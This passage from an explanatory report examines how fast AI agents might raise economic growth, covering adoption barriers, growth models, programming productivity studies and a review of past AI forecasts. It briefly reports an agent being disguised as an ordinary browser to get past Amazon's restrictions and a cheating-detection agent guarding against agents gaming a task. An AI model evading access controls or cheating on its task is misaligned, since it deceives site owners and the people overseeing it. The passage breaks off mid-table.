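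Recent demonstrations also needed more human preparation than the headlines suggested. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about \$900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Before the agents began, Google had also given them specialised roles and added one to detect cheating. The five researchers still accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

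AI companies have also sent people to help their customers. In 2025, OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice on using pesticides. If agents could install themselves easily, OpenAI would not have needed to pay engineers to do this. A later fall in the number of such staff per customer would be good evidence that agents can now be adopted without this help.

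Agents may still pay off sooner than electric motors did, because they affect a much larger cost. Power was such a small part of factory owners' costs that they saved little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. Labour accounts for more than half of costs in the economy as a whole. An agent that did an existing office job well could therefore save a firm a lot of money, giving it a strong reason to adopt before anyone redesigned the office. Redesign would probably bring further gains.

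### What still waits on people

An agent can't take legal responsibility for its work, so a firm that delegates a decision to one keeps the liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording to exclude generative AI from some general liability policies. A better agent makes claims less likely, but lawyers and insurers need a record of its errors before they can price the risk.

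Users also need time to trust AI agents, though perhaps less than the history of earlier technologies would suggest. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of its programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had learned to watch for trouble instead of checking everything. They reached this point after hundreds of sessions, which a full-time programmer might complete in months. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, so trust will probably grow more slowly in jobs where workers can't.

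A firm can give an agent access to its own records, but it needs consent from its bank and suppliers to give the agent access to theirs. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon for customers, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. The customers wanted the agent and the technology worked, but Amazon had a commercial reason to keep the agent out. Such disputes could become more common as agents become more capable, because website owners would have more to lose.

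The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry presents more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories. It expects AI to help overcome them by supplying ideas and handling paperwork, but someone must still manufacture, deliver and install the equipment. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, gives a rough idea of how much work could be done without new equipment. It estimates that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. An agent could in principle do much of that work through existing computers. Most other jobs require a person or machine on site.

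## Could AI agents raise growth far above what earlier technologies did?

Electricity and computers each sped up American productivity growth for about a decade before it slowed again. Many AI researchers and a few economists think AI agents could bring explosive growth, meaning roughly 20 to 30% a year, or about ten times today's rate. Standard growth theory allows this if machines can do all the work that people do, but it usually predicts much slower growth if a few essential tasks still need people.

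### Growth when machines do all the work

In today's economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last. A bakery with ten workers gains a lot from its first oven and almost nothing from its fiftieth, because nobody is free to use it. If machines could do every task, a machine could run the fiftieth oven, and doubling the number of machines would double output.

Suppose that each unit of capital yields $a$ units of output a year, that people save and invest a share $s$ of output, and that a share $\delta$ of capital wears out each year. Output then grows with capital alone, at the rate

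$$g = s\,a - \delta$$

If people save 25% of their income and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows about 3% a year when each unit of capital yields 0.33 units of output a year, and 20% when it yields one unit.

Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. If each dollar of capital produces \$0.33 of output a year ($a$ = 0.33), a fully automated economy still grows about as fast as today's. For $a$ to reach 1, capital has to produce its own value in output every year, like a \$50,000 robot that does \$50,000 worth of work. Software agents might reach that level in some jobs, but $a$ is an average that also includes buildings, roads and power stations. If inventors keep improving the machines, though, $a$ rises and growth accelerates, reaching 25% a year when $a$ is 1.2.

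*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that standard models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. It also weighs objections, such as that governments may restrict AI. Agents that work only through computers could not replace labour in most tasks, because much of the economy's work is physical.

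### Automating research

AI might also speed up growth by speeding up invention. The number of human researchers grows slowly, and each new idea tends to take more work than the last. If AI can do research, better AI amounts to more researchers, who can then make AI better still. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the equation behind this argument:

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

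Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement and $E$ is the amount of research work. A high $\lambda$ means extra work speeds up progress a lot, and a high $\beta$ means ideas quickly get harder to find. If AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$.

When $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. When $\lambda$ is larger, progress keeps accelerating and becomes infinite after

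$$T = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g_0}$$

years, where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. If software is improving by 50% a year and $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.5, that takes four years. If the difference is 0.1, it takes twenty, and if it is slightly below zero, it never happens. Small errors in measuring $\lambda$ or $\beta$ can therefore change the forecast completely.

No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within about a decade because people had fewer children. A feedback loop can therefore run for a very long time and then stop for a reason the equation leaves out.

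*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that this loop could soon matter. Humanity's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's total roughly matches humanity's, AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years.

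Growth might speed up with little warning. Suppose that AI does 1% as much research as people do, and that the amount it does grows tenfold each year while human effort stays the same. Total research effort rises by 9% in the first year, which would not look unusual, then by 82% in the second and 450% in the third.

More effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more results, because many discoveries also need physical experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, showed that research steps that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI does the others. Tom Davidson and three colleagues have since built a model in which explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this debate, that outcome requires AI to take over tasks fast enough.

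### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti model automated production and automated research together. In their model, better ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

They first measured past automation and found that, in American private business since 1950, machines have become more productive at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Because ordinary growth of about 2% a year already depends on a great deal of automation, AI has to take over work faster than earlier machines did to raise growth.

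How much faster growth becomes also depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily people can replace what stays expensive with what AI makes cheap. When $\sigma$ is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. They then imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a share $S$ of about one third of GDP. Output is multiplied by

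$$\left(\frac{1}{1-S}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

The economy grows by less than a fifth at 0.3 and by half at 0.5. It becomes 3.4 times as large at 0.75 and infinitely large at 1.

The gain at 0.3 is so small partly because the calculation leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as valuable there, output would rise by almost 80%. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but many people could change occupation over ten or twenty years. Annual growth would depend on how long the change took, since a gain of 80% is about 12% a year over five years but about 2% a year over thirty.

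How much AI agents can raise growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring an old building. By their formula, if people still do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% makes output about 3.6 times as large. After that, income per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

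Their simulations combine three possibilities for the last tasks with two speeds of improvement in machines.

| Machines improve as fast as | Some tasks always need people | People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Machines eventually do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private business since 1950 | Growth rises slowly for decades, then falls to a low rate | 2.5% a year by 2075 and still rising | Explosive growth, but not within 75 years |
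| In the computer industry | Growth rises quickly, then falls to a low rate | Almost 10% a year by 2040, and infinite income before 2060 | Infinite income before 2060 |

If machines improve only as fast as they have in private business, the three futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in 2050 which one was coming.

The results are very sensitive to how fast machines take over tasks. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if

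$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_0}$$

is greater than 1. Here $h$ is the 0.5% a year by which people improve, $x$ is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_0$ is initial growth in output, which is 3%. In private business $x$ is 1.7%, which makes $\Phi$ almost exactly 1. In the computer industry it is about 4%, which makes $\Phi$ about 2.

Jones and Tonetti obtained these rates by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate which ones machines were doing in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". Their exact value of $\Phi$ for private business is 0.95, which implies that growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. If ChatGPT's rate is twice the true one, $\Phi$ is about 0.57 and growth would approach only 1.3%. The model is a good guide to what the answer depends on, but an error of this size in one input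 is enough to change its forecast from extraordinary growth to ordinary growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) cites the model as an example of why economic models have persuaded so few people on either side.

### The case for faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints and AI researchers mostly do not. The optimists' best argument is that AI agents could take over tasks much faster than any earlier machine. At the private-business rate of 1.7% a year, machines need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. If agents did it in ten years, the rate would be about 7% and $\Phi$ would be about 3.5, well above the level at which growth explodes. Agents may be able to reach a rate that looms and tractors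 could not, because they are easy to copy and already run on existing computers.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. The fastest scenario the blog attributes to Jones reaches 13% by then.

Growth might also accelerate long before machines can do everything. In the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating about 50 to 70%. These numbers surprised the model's builders. They conflict less with Jones and Tonetti's small gains than they seem to, because a moderate rise in the level of output produces a very high growth rate if it happens within a few years.

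RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* estimates how much agency adds to growth by comparing a world with autonomous agents to one that limits AI to tools. The economy with agents grows faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year, and some simulations with extremely fast growth raise the average difference to 3.8 points. RAND assumes that developers have solved safety and control problems, so the comparison leaves out the main reason for limiting AI to tools.

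Proponents also appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that growth is much faster today than before the Industrial Revolution, and was probably faster in farming societies than among hunter-gatherers. Poorer countries have also grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. This shows that people can build factories, roads and cities that fast. But those countries were mostly adopting technologies that others had invented and tested, whereas a country at the frontier would have to invent its own.

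### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues calculated how AI would affect the American economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Charles Jones is a coauthor, so the model also includes weak links, though with a higher elasticity of 0.5.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
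| Gain in productivity where people use it | 35% | 57% | Over 100% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%. Growth in the substantial scenario would already be faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, when the economy grew by 4.7%. In August 2026, the economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical respondent's expectations about AI implied an outcome close to this scenario.

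In the extreme scenario, growth comes almost entirely from AI spreading through office work. Faster research contributes little, adding only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. AI cannot do physical work in the model, so growth would eventually fall back once AI had spread through all cognitive work, unless robots or automated research kept it high.

The model may understate the effect of research because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. The model also covers only the years to 2030, and a loop like the one MacAskill describes might take longer to affect output.

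Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. It reports that some outside economists who read an early draft considered that scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low. Several of Anthropic's leaders expect very fast growth, but the company's own economists treat 15% as the far end of the range.

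### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Nevertheless, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but say this is not a forecast because the uncertainty is so large.

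They recommend first asking how much richer people will be after some number of years, and only then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes

$$2^{1/15} - 1 \approx 4.7\%$$

a year. A tenfold rise takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Growth would probably also accelerate gradually. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% for the next ten to double income on time.

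The arithmetic shows how large a 4 to 5% growth rate would be, and is a good check on casual claims of 30%. But finding a hundredfold rise hard to imagine is weak evidence against it, since few people in 1980 would have believed how rich China would be by 2010.

Their main argument is that double-digit growth depends on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
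- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI has automated, instead of on personal services or on land and other scarce things.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks by AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The outcome requires all five conditions, so it is much less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. They are probably not independent, since AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, and this makes it more likely that all five would hold together.

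The list is also stricter than the theory requires. In the simple model of full automation, growth reaches 20% without any improvement in technology, so explosive progress in research could produce fast growth but isn't necessary for it. Cyberattacks could reduce growth without preventing it, unless they were extremely destructive. But Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links could speed up AI's harms even though they slow its benefits, because an attack that disables one essential link, such as the financial system, can stop everything that depends on it.

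The assumption about buyers reflects an old worry that people without jobs can't buy what machines make. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who made this argument about mass production. But any income from the extra output that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend or invest it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income is about the same as it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Demand would fall short only if owners wanted to save much more than firms wanted to invest.

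The assumptions about fast automation and about spending seem the most doubtful. Fast automation requires people to adopt AI far more quickly than any earlier general-purpose technology, including in work that needs robots. Spending could also shift towards whatever AI can't do, as in Baumol's cost disease.

Moll, but not Imas, has bet on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also count only humans as people. MacAskill has staked \$10,000 against Moll's \$40,000, and other participants bring the totals to \$60,000 and \$240,000.

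At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Its members may think the chance is well above that, since they took the bet even though they would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where the money would matter less to them. The bet ends in 2033, so a win for Moll would not rule out explosive growth later. Moll would probably lose narrowly if growth were as fast as in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

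### Checking the work and wanting the results

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks that AI may not even match the ten years of faster growth that computers brought. Computers made it quicker to calculate and to find information, and people could usually rely on the result. A spreadsheet may contain bad numbers, but it doesn't make up arithmetic. AI writes reports and programs that can be wrong and still look right, so someone with expert knowledge has to check them. Frey calls this the "verification tax":

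$$\text{net time saved} = \text{time saved in producing the work} - \text{time spent checking it}$$

In April 2026, for example, the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to deal with invented citations in a court filing, which opposing lawyers had found and the firm's own reviewers had missed. Agents make such mistakes more harmful, because an agent can act on an error before anyone checks it. Frey also fears that firms will hire fewer junior staff and so lose the people who would have learned to check AI's work.

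This argument is strong in law and medicine, where a wrong answer can be hard to recognise. It is weaker where software can check the answer, as it can with a formal mathematical proof. Frey also relies on a trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, but they used tools from early 2025, which were far less capable than those of late 2026. The tax will probably fall as AI becomes more reliable, though perhaps slowly in professions where a named person must answer for every mistake.

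Diane Coyle (2026), in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, doubts that even AI that worked perfectly would keep driving growth once it was cheap and abundant. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity is now essential to almost everything, yet generating it makes up only about 2% of British GDP. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way, while people spend more on relationships, trust and things made by hand.

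Coyle's argument depends on people continuing to want things that AI can't provide. Electricity became a small part of the economy because it left so much other work to do. If AI and robots could do nearly all of that work too, people would have little to spend money on that AI couldn't provide. The exception would be work that people value because a person does it, such as a live concert or a friend's advice. Nobody knows how much people would pay for such work if everything else were cheap, but even a moderate share of spending would keep growth well below the rates in the simplest models.

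### Do agents remove bottlenecks?

Programming is the best place to look for an answer because programmers adopted agents early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

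Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only about 50% more projects and released only about 30% more software.

The contrast between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the bottleneck. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. The 30% therefore reflects only the earlier tools and is more fairly compared with their 140%. Even then, most of the gain in writing code is lost before the software is released.

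Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, which supports their view that weak links are a major constraint. The effect on users was even smaller. Many more new apps appeared in the main app stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even if AI raised the value of all software by 30%, GDP would rise by only about 0.6%.

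Firms may be able to do better than individual developers by reorganising the later steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for others to review. Average monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

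AI probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further with continued use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

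Human reviewers then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so the company gave much of the checking to AI as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also became less likely to comment and more likely to simply approve the change.

This is some of the best evidence that agents can ease a bottleneck they helped create. The company kept accepting most of the new code, and developers did not have to undo changes more often. But undone changes are a crude measure of quality, because a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Reviewers who read less code also learn less about how the system works. He and colleagues did not measure the additional code's value to customers.

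Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable. It set no limit on spending on AI tools, and its monthly spending on the main one rose from \$42 to \$856 per developer in nine months. AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the estimate for older ones was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Banks, hospitals and governments run on much older systems, so agents may raise their output less until someone replaces the old code. Agents could help replace it, but people would still have to check that the new system paid every pension and recorded every prescription correctly before they switched off the old one.

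## Have forecasts about AI been too high or too low?

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI research expected far too much of it, and sceptics still quote them. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. But the boldest forecasts of its economic impact have mostly been wrong or cannot yet be judged, and people who expected little change in output and employment by 2026 were right.

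### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion was one of four that he and Allen Newell made in a 1957 lecture. They also said that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The theorem arrived about as late as the chess champion. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old. Whether that theorem was important is debatable, but AI has solved problems in 2026 that clearly are.

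In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and more than forty years later no machine can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. Minsky's deadline was less exact, but about sixty years have passed, which is longer than a generation.

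These forecasts were bolder than most of the field's. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of old AI forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated it. Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists produced a much better forecast than Simon's, though hardly anyone quotes it. Asked when computers would match adult human intelligence, they typically said in about fifty years.

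Sceptics have also been wrong. Rodney Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, "and I believe again now". He called the success of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, an isolated event and saw no reason to expect steady progress. Four months earlier, researchers at Google had published the design that today's language models are based on. Brooks's warning that robots and AI would take far longer to deploy than people imagined has held up better, at least for driverless cars.

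### Radiologists and the 47%

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. This was a forecast about capability, but his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. His forecast of what the software would be able to do was more accurate. By 2025 it could match radiologists at finding particular conditions in test images, though it often did worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data. Hinton told the *New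 York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

By one count that Mousa cites, radiologists spend only about 36% of their time reading images. If software did all of that reading instantly and the rest of the job stayed the same, each radiologist could handle at most 56% more patients. Cheaper and faster readings would also encourage doctors to order more scans. Hinton could have found out in 2016 how radiologists spend their day, and he would have learned more about their prospects from that than from advances in image recognition.

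The most quoted number about automation and jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classified 47% of American employment as at high risk of automation. Frey now doubts that AI will raise productivity as much as computers did. For the 2013 paper, he and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers to help them judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model that related those judgements to features of each job, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needed. With this model they estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, and they counted an occupation as high risk if its probability was above 70%.

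Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and gave the timescale only as "perhaps a decade or two". The 47% was therefore a forecast of the share of jobs that technology could automate, but many readers took it as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

Brooks ridiculed a news story in which the number of grounds and maintenance workers fell from a million to 50,000. That story probably came from a misreading of this kind. Frey and Osborne gave groundskeepers a 95% probability of being automatable, and misreading this as a loss of 95% of the million jobs leaves exactly 50,000.

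The 47% would have been very wrong as a forecast of job losses, because American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. It is harder to judge as a forecast of capability. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) objected that most jobs in a "high risk" occupation include some tasks that are hard to automate. Using the tasks that individual workers reported, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations also looks poor now. They rated mathematicians less likely to be automated than gardeners, with a probability of about 5%, but AI has since advanced much faster in mathematics than in gardening.

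### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

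| Result AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so one result that forecasters thought unlikely is only weak evidence that they were wrong. But if the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four results independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. Using the experts' probabilities, it would have been about 1 in 500. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, however, so they were not really independent, and the forecasters made something closer to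 one large mistake than four separate ones.

The forecasters had good reason to be careful, since the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded accuracy. They also weren't pessimistic about technology in general, because they expected far too much of climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was \$3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was \$4.50, but it cost \$7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

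In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. This fits Tichy's view that specialists are optimistic about their own subjects, and it suggests that the experts did better on AI partly because the field happened to move fast.

Across all 38 questions, the typical forecaster was no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

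### Forecasts for 2025

People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most with a few years' experience in AI, predicted how it would develop during 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecasts for five benchmarks, or standard tests, were mostly close to the actual results.

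| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of a human expert | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

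Forecasters expected too much only on SWE-Bench Verified. Some had reasoned that AI companies would train their models for this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores stayed so low. The best model scored 80.9%, although the many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

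The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue (the latest rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) of \$16 billion by the end of 2025. They had \$30.4 billion, about 1.9 times as much. About half of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of \$4.7 billion. Revenue had already reached about \$6.4 billion by the end of 2024, 1.36 times that figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, as forecasters expected revenue to multiply by 3.4 and it multiplied by about 4.75.

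The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

A few forecasts of capability were too high even in this period. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after its publication in April 2025, would come after 32 months, in December 2027. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were again lower than forecast. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the scenario's \$18 billion.

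### Who underestimated AI most?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
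|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | \$90 billion | \$100 billion by July 2026 |
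| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | \$38 billion | About \$65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd forecast more progress than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath was still far too low. One reason he gives is that he expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when their growth was closer to multiplication. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in four months. Adding two points every four months gives 12% after another 16 months, while doubling every four months gives 64%. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

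The largest miss is in the last row of the table. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven "Millennium" problems, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the one about the equations of fluid flow. More than a thousand AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind. Todd had put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance to AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2040. That forecast correctly rated the event more likely than not, but few people who spread a 60% chance over fifteen years can have expected it within one.

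Company leaders' forecasts did much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and marked only one, gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, as correct. The four failures were Hinton's remark about radiologists, Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

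The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Todd found that what company leaders said would take six months usually took six to eighteen, and a forecast that comes true a year late would be counted as a failure in a strict ledger. Most of the ledger's failed forecasts are about AI taking over people's work, while AI's clearest successes in Todd's assessment are in tests. Both lists are short, and the choice of questions strongly affected the scores.

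### How experts changed their minds

The panel that Murphy and colleagues described gives its views on AI about once a month. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of panelists who took part both times.

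| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
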